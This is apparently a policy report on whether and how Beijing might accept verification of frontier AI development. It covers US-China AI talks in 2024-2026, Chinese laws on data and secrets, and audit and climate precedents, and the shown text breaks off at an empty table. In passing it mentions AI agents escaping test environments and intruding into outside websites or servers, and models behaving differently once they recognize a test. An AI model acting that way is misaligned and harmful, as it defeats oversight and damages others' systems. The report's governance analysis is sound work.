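# Conditions under which Beijing might accept verification of frontier AI development

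## What China would be asked to accept, and where the talks stand

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and verification means checking, by agreed methods, whether a party keeps a rule it has accepted. The idea of verification comes from arms control, where nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles and gave each side the right to count the other's. No such arrangement exists for AI. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the leading models, so an international rule on frontier AI would mean little without both governments, and neither has much reason to take the other's word. This report therefore asks what could lead Beijing to let outsiders check.

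The evidence that outside inspectors would need depends on the rule. If two states agreed on a ceiling for compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, inspectors could in principle check it from chip counts and electricity records, without reading any company's code. A rule that developers must test models for dangerous abilities before release would call for evidence about the models themselves. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions concerns systems that no state willingly shows to anyone. American officials have talked publicly about testing, and both the American and Chinese governments have talked publicly about human control of weapons. Neither government has publicly proposed a compute ceiling.

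### Five levels of intrusiveness

Intrusiveness is how much a method reveals to the other side beyond the fact in question. Inspectors who want to know only whether a training run stayed under a ceiling may also learn which chips a company owns, who its customers are and how it trains its models. The possible methods run from very little exposure to a great deal:

1. Exchange of testing methods. Each side explains how it examines models, without handing over a model. Example: two institutes compare their ways of catching a model that behaves differently once it recognizes a test.
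2. Incident notification. One side tells the other that something has gone wrong. Example: Washington warns Beijing that an American AI agent has escaped its test environment and is probing Chinese servers.
3. Declarations. A party gives a written account of its facilities, chips, models or training runs, which others may then check. Example: a yearly list of every data center that holds more than an agreed number of AI chips.
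4. Remote or hardware-based checks. The other side gathers evidence from a distance, or from a device inside the equipment. Example: a component on each chip that records how much computing the chip has done.
5. On-site inspection. Foreign or international inspectors enter a laboratory, data center or factory. Example: a team counts the chips in a hall and compares the number with the declaration, under negotiated limits on what it may see, copy or remove (managed access, in the language of arms control).

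Verification measures can be ranked only roughly by how intrusive they are. States already watch each other with satellites and signals intelligence, which arms controllers call national technical means, without asking permission, so Beijing already lives with some remote checking. A recording device on chips in a Chinese data center would need Chinese consent and, if badly designed, could reveal more than a short, well-managed visit. Exchanges of testing methods can also lead to requests for access to the systems themselves. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the institutions behind the US-China talks, describes Chinese researchers who argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system being assessed. Officials in Washington can easily interpret that as a request for American technology.

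Verification in the strict sense begins when one party makes a declaration and allows another to test it. Exchanging testing methods and reporting incidents do not meet this standard, because neither includes a check. A government that receives an incident notice has no agreed way to find out whether it is true or how many other incidents went unreported.

Both governments have agreed in writing to a channel for incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange testing methods, but Chinese officials have spoken only of exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI. Neither government has publicly proposed to the other any declaration of chips or training runs, any device on hardware or any visit by inspectors.

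Several American specialists think the early stage should stay that modest. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered an October 2026 Brookings Institution event where the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before any negotiation over what each side must disclose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that technical exchanges could improve safety practice without binding restraints. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data it would need. That lack of data could also be a reason to seek declarations, which are a usual way to get it.

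### The talks from 2024 to 2026

Chinese and American officials first met for government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American delegation. Asia Society points out that China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania rather than the ministry's arms control department. This suggests that Beijing saw AI more as one issue in its relations with Washington than as a weapon to limit.

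In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement of principle included no means of verification, and some eighteen months later it was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel ended after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames its staffing, since generalist diplomats ran it without the agencies that can test models. That may be part of the reason, but a new president is often enough to end a channel that has met only once.

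Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 revived the idea. China's foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter analysis from the days after the summit. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated the agreement on 19 May. Bessent described a narrower purpose, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. Keeping models from criminals and terrorists is a comfortable place to start because it does not obviously require either government to look inside the other's laboratories. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

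The first session took place in New York on 20 September, alongside trade negotiations between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quoted his hope of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Xinhua's report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gave the AI talks one line, saying that the delegations "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Four days later the commerce ministry gave a little more detail. Its spokesman called the session the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said it fell under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultation, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

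Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, announced two results: a dialogue to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House published matching terms but called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese name is the China-US AI Dialogue. It also said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred phrase for the technology. The wording of the channel matters more than the difference in names. Washington had asked for notification, which suggests a duty to report incidents, but the two governments settled on communication, which suggests a line that either side may use.

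They also did not settle what the line is for. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu raised the same problem with AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asking whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who sits at each end. In the same report, the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised a harder case, in which AI agents get into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure and it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack is under way. That case became less hypothetical when OpenAI admitted that its own agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal.

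The state-media commentary account Yuyuan Tantian then published an agenda for the November China-US AI dialogue, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, drawing partly on people it described as involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. It proposed that the two countries agree on how to grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control (an AI system acting outside human direction in ways its operators cannot readily stop). They would also decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and bring more countries into the conversation. This is the most detailed Chinese proposal on the incident channel so far, though it has no official standing.

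On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed the direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days later the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors in Beijing that the two countries should expand dialogue and cooperation on AI and oppose the tendency to treat everything as a security question, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

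Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new curbs on Chinese access to American AI chips. In its readout, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

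No written statement from the meeting contains that military understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote of human control in general and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. The report also asked whether the Americans would be satisfied if a commander approved a whole operation, or only if a commander approved every strike. After Shenzhen, the two sides demonstrably share a principle about human control of AI, but so far only the Americans claim that the conversation extended it to military operations.

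### The November session and the Miami summit

Sources disagree on whether the dialogue has held its first session. The Chinese commerce ministry counts New York in September, but some press reports, such as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, describe the November talks as the inaugural ones. In Taiwan, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round, with preparations again running through the trade mechanism. The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have been that round, because Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the round as due that month. No readout of a session on 27 November had come to light by early December, and it remains uncertain whether the meeting was postponed or took place unannounced.

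Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, their fourth meeting of the year. The agenda so far is mostly trade. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), and Reuters expected the two presidents to take up both the truce and a set of tariff cuts in Miami. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported. That plan could include an AI item, but neither government has announced one.

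Talks between the American and Chinese militaries give a rough idea of how fast an incident channel might take shape. The two sides have long discussed encounters at sea and in the air, and in November they met in Washington and Shanghai. Even so, a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had disclosed after the September summit, was still unfinished at last report. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributed the slow progress to differing views within the American administration. A channel for AI incidents may well take longer, because collisions between ships or aircraft are easier to define.

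### Who in Beijing has a say

No single Chinese agency could sign and carry out a verification agreement. The middle column of the table follows Asia Society's map of the institutions, which is the most detailed public one. The right-hand column is inferred from the institutions' responsibilities, since no Chinese official has described how China would decide on such an agreement.

| Actor | Remit | Likely part in a verification decision |
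|---|---|---|
| Party leadership: Xi Jinping, Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang | Cai is Xi's chief of staff and sits on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace; Ding oversees economic planning and the science agenda | Final approval, and the power to overrule any ministry |
| Vice premier He Lifeng and the commerce ministry | Trade talks with Washington, export controls | Leads the current talks; can link AI to tariffs |
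| Foreign ministry | International AI diplomacy, United Nations | Drafts and defends the text; cannot order a laboratory to open |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, data security, filing of generative AI services | Already collects information from developers |
| Ministries of industry and of science, and the National Development and Reform Commission | Technical standards, research funding, data center planning | Could compile a declaration of chips and facilities |
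| Ministries of state security and public security | Intelligence, cybercrime, network protection | Judge what foreigners may see |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses of AI; tracks commercial breakthroughs | Can object wherever a site has military users |

The people in the talks therefore do not control the institutions that would have to accept verification. Asia Society's central argument is that, in both countries, expertise on frontier models and authority over them belong to separate bodies, and that Beijing still has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. Scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi have standing with officials and contacts abroad, but no mandate to negotiate. Threat assessments may reach top leaders faster than diplomatic proposals do, because many of the assessments pass through the cyberspace system, which Cai oversees. All this is an outside reading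 of organization charts and career histories, which are better evidence of who could block an agreement than of who would.

Diplomats ran the 2024 talks. Because of He Lifeng's role, trade negotiators are running the 2026 talks, which follow the calendar of the tariff truce. This gives the AI dialogue a regular meeting and a senior sponsor, but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs and chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in May that chip exports should be discussed in separate meetings to preserve a good atmosphere.

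### How to weigh the sources

Official texts (ministry readouts, agreed documents and the answers of named spokesmen) carry the most weight because only they commit the Chinese government to anything. Their wording is deliberate, so a change from "notification" to "communication" may be significant. But a readout is selective, and it is good evidence only of the position of the government that issued it. Bessent's account of what Xi accepted in Shenzhen is an official American statement, but it is hearsay about the Chinese position.

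Party newspapers and state media come next, and what they publish varies in authority. When Xinhua releases the outcome of a summit, it is relaying an official text. A commentary in *People's Daily* or a post by Yuyuan Tantian shows what the authorities are willing to see published, which helps in spotting a change of direction but does not bind anyone. Publication inside China does not make a text official either. For example, the Caixin article of 24 November, which proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, is a signed opinion piece.

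Scholars at state-linked institutes are weaker evidence of policy than official statements, but they have been a fair guide to its direction. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* surveys such scholars and says that their views are not government policy. In it, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called in May for exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By September the two governments had agreed on an incident channel, though Washington says the idea was its own. In the same survey, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepted mutual exchange on incident reports and evaluation methods but rejected compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. Her personal position is more explicit than anything in the official record.

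Foreign analysts are strongest on American politics and the structure of Chinese institutions, and weakest on what Chinese leaders intend. Their work can also be out of date within hours. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary dated 25 September, described the Washington summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published the terms of the dialogue and the channel.

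The top tier of this ranking contains nothing on verification. As of early December 2026, no Chinese official text was known to accept declarations of chips or training runs, monitoring devices on hardware, or foreign inspectors in a laboratory. The official statements on the dialogue, as reported in the press, do not explicitly refuse these measures either. They also do not define an AI incident, name the offices at each end of the channel or set a deadline for using it. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance on military AI, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed. Washington has offered no verification model for Beijing to respond to, and Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" in his APEC remarks. The closest Chinese state media has come to verification is a passing line from Yuyuan Tantian that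 the incident mechanism should include some constraint on a side that fails to report. Applying that constraint would require the other side to be able to find out that an incident had happened.

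## Sovereignty and secrecy: the case that foreign inspection is ruled out

Detecting an unreported AI incident could require inspecting a foreign laboratory, and many observers expect that Beijing would never agree to this. Chinese leaders have presented non-interference as a basis of their foreign policy since the 1950s. Their government has included respect for sovereignty in its main documents on AI, and Chinese courts can imprison an employee who passes certain records to a foreigner. The Communist Party also uses AI for censorship and policing, so an inspector checking a safety rule might learn a good deal about how the Party governs.

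Beijing also has an old grievance about inspection. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present. The search found none of the suspected chemicals, but Washington refused to apologize. Chinese officials who oppose inspection of AI laboratories can cite the Yinhe as a case in which China accepted a search prompted by American intelligence and gained nothing.

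Officials probably also have personal reasons to refuse access, since they risk little by refusing and would be blamed for a leak if they approved. If these reasons are decisive, better terms would not help, and Beijing would reject a narrow, reciprocal inspection under the United Nations as firmly as an American one. Chinese texts, law and past conduct all bear on whether the objection is that absolute.

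### What the Chinese texts rule out

The sovereignty clause in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) is mainly about suppliers. Under it, countries that provide AI products and services abroad should respect the buying country's "national sovereignty" and obey its laws, and nobody should use AI for "intervening in other countries' internal affairs". This rules out, for example, an American company ignoring Chinese content rules while serving Chinese users. The clause does not directly apply to an inspector who enters a data center under an agreement China has signed.

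A later passage could be more useful to an opponent of inspection. It calls for international governance "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which a Chinese negotiator could cite against any uniform standard. But the ministry also proposed risk-based testing and assessment, and called for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", without specifying who would do the reviewing. It also supported discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

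The government's position on sovereignty became more general in 2025. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), issued at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai and published by the foreign ministry, lists "respecting national sovereignty" among the principles of AI governance as a whole. It also calls for a UN-centered system of digital governance that respects sovereignty and "developmental differences". This is a clear objection to rules that a few Western states write and others must follow. The plan nevertheless calls for sharing information on AI safety risks and developing emergency responses. In a passage on helping developing countries, it encourages leading AI countries to work on "building mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Mutual recognition normally means that one country accepts another's test results, so neither has to undergo a foreign inspection.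 The plan does not explain why countries should trust each other's tests, which mutual recognition would require.

The English text of Xi's keynote at the Shanghai conference in July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), does not contain the words "sovereignty" or "non-interference". The closest he came was to oppose overstretching national security and "placing one country's security over that of others". *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, linked the complaint about overstretching to American curbs on sharing technology. A month earlier, a *People's Daily* commentary had made a similar complaint, attacking chip export controls and restrictions on investment and cloud computing, according to *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026).

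In his speech to the World AI Conference, Xi called for a "consensus-based global governance framework", and a consensus rule would let China block whatever it disliked. He also called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified that last phrase as his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. She doubted that it showed concern about alignment as Western researchers understand it. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thought the speech could open the way to a fuller discussion of safety, including with Washington. But domestic monitoring by Chinese agencies would satisfy everything Xi asked for.

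The missing words are not evidence of a concession, because they appear elsewhere. Johanna Costigan, in the same forum, noted that the new initiative on AI agents from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had a section on "respecting diverse governance models". The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security bloc that includes China and Russia, agreed to build AI dialogue "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. They also promoted "reciprocity" in global AI governance.

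China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has a similar emphasis. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the Shanghai-based body the day before Xi's speech. The foreign ministry's official summary, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes a body for cooperation and governance that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and does not mention inspection. A commentary from the state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), had placed non-interference at the core of the organization's mission.

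None of these texts explicitly forbids on-site inspection. They consistently oppose foreign pressure: rules made without Chinese consent, AI products that ignore local law, and security measures that hold back Chinese technology. Because Beijing would consent to inspection by signing an agreement, the doctrine does not make inspection impossible, but it gives Beijing a ready reason to refuse and a large say over the terms.

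### The laws that stop a company from answering

If an inspector from an American agency asked an engineer at a Chinese AI company for the logs of a training run, the engineer would have to consider several laws before replying.

| Provision | What needs approval or is forbidden | Who can approve | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in mainland China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies | "Competent authorities", which the law does not name | Company: up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million with possible suspension or loss of license if the consequences are serious. Responsible staff: up to 500,000 yuan |
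| Data Security Law, Article 31 | Sending "important data" abroad outside the official rules | The CAC and other departments set the rules | Fines, suspension or loss of license |
| State Secrets Law, Articles 37 and 40 | Giving state secrets to a foreign body; opening a closed site | Set by separate state regulations; the "relevant departments" for closed sites | Under the Criminal Law, usually five to ten years in prison for illegally giving secrets to foreigners, and more in grave cases |
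| National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 29 | Revealing secrets of intelligence work | No approval procedure | Up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution |

Article 36, the provision that foreign lawyers cite most often, is narrower than its reputation as a barrier to foreign inspection suggests. In DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), it covers requests from "justice or law enforcement institutions". A technical inspectorate set up by treaty might not be one, although Chinese authorities could easily decide that it was. Even then, the article requires them to handle such requests under treaties or agreements that China has joined, or on the principle of equality and reciprocity, so it already includes a procedure for admitting a foreign inspector.

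The procedure is of little use to a company acting alone. The American law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) pointed out that the law does not name the competent authority or explain how to apply to it. A fine of 5 million yuan would not trouble a large developer, but losing its license would, and the personal fines give individual employees a reason to refuse. The Data Security Law also defines a class of "core" data, related to national security and the lifelines of the economy. Violations involving this data can bring fines of up to 10 million yuan and criminal charges. Officials could plausibly classify a leading model's weights (its learned numerical values) as core data.

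Enforcement has reached ordinary commercial transfers. In his *Testimony* to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Cory (2026) said that Chinese regulators penalized Dior in September 2025 for sending personal information to its French parent company without approval. If a company can be penalized for sending customer data to its own headquarters, few Chinese engineers would hand training records to an American official on their own initiative.

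The State Secrets Law covers less information than the Data Security Law but carries heavier punishment. It requires every organization and citizen to keep state secrets, and its list of possible secrets includes science and technology, according to Lexis China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). The legislature revised the law in February 2024 after two readings instead of the usual three, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). The most important change for inspection is to who may approve a disclosure. NPC Observer's side-by-side comparison, *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), shows that the 2010 text required approval from a central or provincial government department and a confidentiality agreement with the foreign party, while the 2024 text refers only to "relevant state regulations". Beijing can therefore change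 the procedure without going back to the legislature.

The revision also requires state bodies and organizations that handle secrets to protect data that becomes a state secret once they have gathered or linked it. This could affect even a modest form of verification, in which China declares its data centers without admitting inspectors. The address and power supply of one data center may be public, but a national list of data centers with the number of AI chips in each might count as a secret. Declaring it would then need approval from the secrecy authorities.

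Lawyers disagree about how far the revised State Secrets Law extends into business. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* treats the law as covering "work secrets", which are sensitive official information below the level of a state secret. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the law leaves these to separate rules, which apply mainly to government bodies. On either reading, an AI company with government or military customers faces more legal risk than one that sells only to consumers.

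Foreign commentators often cite the National Intelligence Law as a reason to distrust Chinese companies, but it has less to do with inspection than the other two laws. The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep its secrets, but it has no clause on foreign requests for information. It would affect verification indirectly, because a laboratory that had helped an intelligence agency could not tell an inspector about it, and so the inspector could never fully rely on the laboratory's answers.

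Cory believes China deliberately requires companies to classify data, store it locally and ask permission to move it, while the state keeps almost unlimited access for itself. He also found no publicly documented direct engagement between the CAC and any American government agency. That is a problem for the China-US AI Dialogue, because the CAC already collects information from Chinese AI developers and would be an obvious body to approve sharing it.

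Cory's evidence supports the conclusion that companies and individuals cannot legally cooperate with foreigners unless the state agrees, not that inspection is banned. The laws put few limits on the state's own power to agree. A Chinese laboratory could not quietly negotiate access with a foreign evaluator and then show the government that it had worked. Verification would have to begin with a political decision, after which the agencies could issue the necessary permissions, as happened with auditors in 2022.

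### Auditors and the threat of delisting

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms based abroad. For more than a decade, China did not let it inspect firms there. Chinese regulators argued that foreign inspections infringed sovereignty and that audit papers might contain state secrets. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting networks in 2012 for withholding audit papers, the firms replied that Chinese law forbade them to hand the papers over.

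The ban became more explicit in 2020. Article 177 of China's revised Securities Law prohibits foreign securities regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence in China. It also prohibits anyone from sending documents about securities business abroad without official consent. Chinese officials have published no statement of principle this firm about AI inspections.

Washington then put more pressure on Beijing to allow inspections. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had fabricated about $300 million in sales. Congress responded that December with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bars a company's shares from American exchanges if the PCAOB has been unable to inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. Congress later shortened the period to two. More than 200 Chinese companies, including Alibaba,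 were at risk of delisting.

On 26 August 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement on audit inspections with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB announced that it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and that its staff would see complete, unredacted audit papers and could interview anyone involved. The Chinese securities regulator said that the Americans would obtain papers through the Chinese authorities and conduct interviews with Chinese participation, and that both countries had equal rights to inspect. Both accounts can be true. The difference between them resembles the later one over whether the AI incident channel is for "notification" or "communication", except that here the Americans could test whether the arrangement worked.

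Using Hong Kong made the arrangement easier, because American inspectors could begin reviewing papers on mainland companies without going to an office in Beijing. The accounting firms brought the papers from the mainland to the city, where more than 30 PCAOB staff worked for about nine weeks from September 2022. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and selected four audits at each. In December the PCAOB declared that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its earlier finding that China was blocking it.

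The inspectors evidently saw what they needed, because their May 2023 reports listed serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. In those seven, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That November the board fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million over staff who had shared answers in internal training tests. Inspections continued, and through the end of 2024 the board had not again declared that China was blocking access. Beijing had therefore accepted real inspections, along with foreign findings that embarrassed Chinese firms and foreign penalties against them.

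Some of the most sensitive companies, however, were already leaving. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would delist from New York, and two state airlines followed in January 2023. The companies gave administrative and commercial reasons, and the timing does not prove that Beijing was putting their audit papers out of inspectors' reach. But the delistings do show that China could limit what it exposed by withdrawing companies from the American market, while accepting inspection for those that stayed.

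Beijing could also conclude that the auditors' cooperation met one American demand without protecting their clients from others. In May 2025 two senior Republicans, Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott, asked the SEC to delist 25 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, over alleged military ties. Before opening an AI laboratory to inspectors, Chinese officials may therefore want to know what the United States would permanently give up in return.

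China dropped its objection to audit inspections less than two years after Congress set a credible deadline. It used the state's power to grant approval, without first repealing Article 177 or rewriting the Data Security Law, which had taken effect in September 2021. In February 2023 it issued new confidentiality rules that left out an older requirement that Chinese regulators lead on-site inspections. This is strong evidence that a legal ban can give way to a political decision. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most Chinese AI laboratories do not depend on American stock exchanges, and Washington has already imposed many of its chip restrictions without offering to lift them in return for inspection.

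### Emissions reports from Copenhagen to Paris

China's position on verification changed more slowly in climate diplomacy, where it faced no threat comparable to delisting. By the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, China was the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide. The United States wanted a way to check whether large developing countries were carrying out their climate pledges, and it tied its support for a goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance to transparency. China resisted international verification of actions it had paid for itself. Its negotiator He Yafei said China could accept dialogue and cooperation that were not intrusive and did not infringe its sovereignty.

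Under the compromise in the Copenhagen Accord, developing countries would measure and verify their own actions, report the results every two years and accept "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that would respect national sovereignty. Actions supported by foreign money would be subject to international verification. The wording let Beijing deny that outsiders were verifying its domestic policies, but gave other governments a regular opportunity to ask about them.

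A year later, at Cancún, governments agreed that the process would be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty". Technical experts would analyze a country's report in consultation with its government, and other governments could then ask questions, but nobody would assess whether the country's policies were appropriate. China submitted its first report under this system in January 2017, after the 2014 date governments had set.

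The 2015 Paris Agreement kept the assurances about sovereignty and extended the obligations. Article 13 requires every party, including the United States and China, to provide an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress toward its national target. Technical experts review the information and identify areas for improvement, but they must do so in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty". Developing countries get flexibility where they lack capacity, a Chinese concern that Xi and Barack Obama had acknowledged in a joint statement in September 2015.

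Countries adopted detailed rules at Katowice in 2018. Reviewers may work at a central location, remotely or inside the country under review. They may not make political judgments or comment on whether a national target is adequate. A developing country that needs flexibility may choose a centralized review instead of a visit, though the rules encourage it to accept the visit. China filed its first report under the Paris system at the end of 2024.

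Over fifteen years, China moved from resisting outside verification to accepting a standing duty to report and undergo expert review. The sovereignty language hardly changed while the procedure became more demanding. Diplomats who want an AI agreement could reasonably try the same approach by agreeing early that reviews will be non-punitive, confining reviewers to a defined question, and adding detail over several rounds.

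Under this approach, a climate reviewer can report that an inventory is incomplete but cannot force a government to correct it, and the government chooses its own target. This may be tolerable for emissions, because the harm from a few years of misreporting is gradual, but a secret training run for a dangerous model could do harm before the next biennial review. If "non-intrusive" came to mean that inspectors could never check a declaration against other evidence, the process would help build confidence but would not be verification.

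### Where the objection is likely to hold

Beijing's objection in principle seems to be to inspection without its consent. It is very unlikely to accept an inspection regime written by others, or one that lets a foreign agency enter Chinese territory on its own authority. It also has strong reasons to shield the Party, the military and the security services from inspection, whatever the terms. Chinese scholars who favor cooperation also set limits. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, for instance, has rejected audits of model weights.

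The rest looks more like bargaining over terms. In the audit case, Beijing wanted Chinese officials in the process, a formal claim to equal rights and a convenient location. In the climate case, it wanted gentle wording, no penalties and limits on what reviewers could judge. Once it had these, it accepted foreign scrutiny that it had earlier called an infringement of sovereignty. China also admits international inspectors to declared chemical sites and some civilian nuclear facilities. So China does accept some foreign inspection, and its sovereignty language on AI is a poor guide to the terms it would eventually agree to.

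Secrecy is the harder part of the objection, since audit papers and emissions inventories are easier to share than the contents of an AI laboratory. Audit papers describe past transactions using accounting methods common to firms around the world, so an inspector may learn something commercially sensitive about Alibaba from them but not how to build a competitor. Good access to a leading AI laboratory might let an inspector learn a training method that took years to develop, even without copying a file. Model weights are even more sensitive, because anyone who obtains them can run the model.

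Beijing gains less from hiding its emissions than from hiding the details of its AI development. Foreign researchers can estimate China's emissions from fuel use, trade data and satellite measurements, so an official inventory mostly makes their estimates more precise. Satellite images can sometimes reveal a large data center by its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they cannot show what model it is training or whether that model passed a safety test. Foreign governments would have to ask for more access to learn this than they need to check emissions.

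The two precedents therefore support some methods much better than others. A declaration of large data centers, with limited checks on chip numbers, would resemble emissions reporting if the secrecy authorities cleared the combined list. A review of selected test records at a neutral site such as Hong Kong would resemble the audit inspections. Neither precedent gives much reason to expect Beijing to allow open-ended access to a leading developer's code and weights. An investigation that might assign blame could be even harder to arrange, as the dispute over the World Health Organization's mission to Wuhan suggests.

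## The capability gap: fear that verified limits would fix a US lead

Even an inspection that protected every Chinese secret could leave China worse off, because the limits being verified might keep American companies ahead. The strongest AI models are American, so if both countries agreed to stop where they are, China would be promising to stay second and helping foreigners confirm that it had. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assumes that Beijing will never sign a deal that makes it second for good, and concludes that Washington would have to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University put the concern more mildly in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), writing that "No major power wants to fall behind".

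Verification makes the problem worse for the side that is behind. A government under an unverified limit can still hope to catch up quietly, but inspections would remove that hope and show the leading country how far behind its rival is. Whether Beijing should fear this depends on where the limit is set.

### A six-month gap under three rules

Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on an agreed capability scale, the follower's best scores 94, and both sides improve by one point a month. Without any rule, the follower stays six months behind. These invented numbers can be used to compare a freeze with two kinds of ceiling.

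| Rule | Leader after 18 months | Follower after 18 months | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
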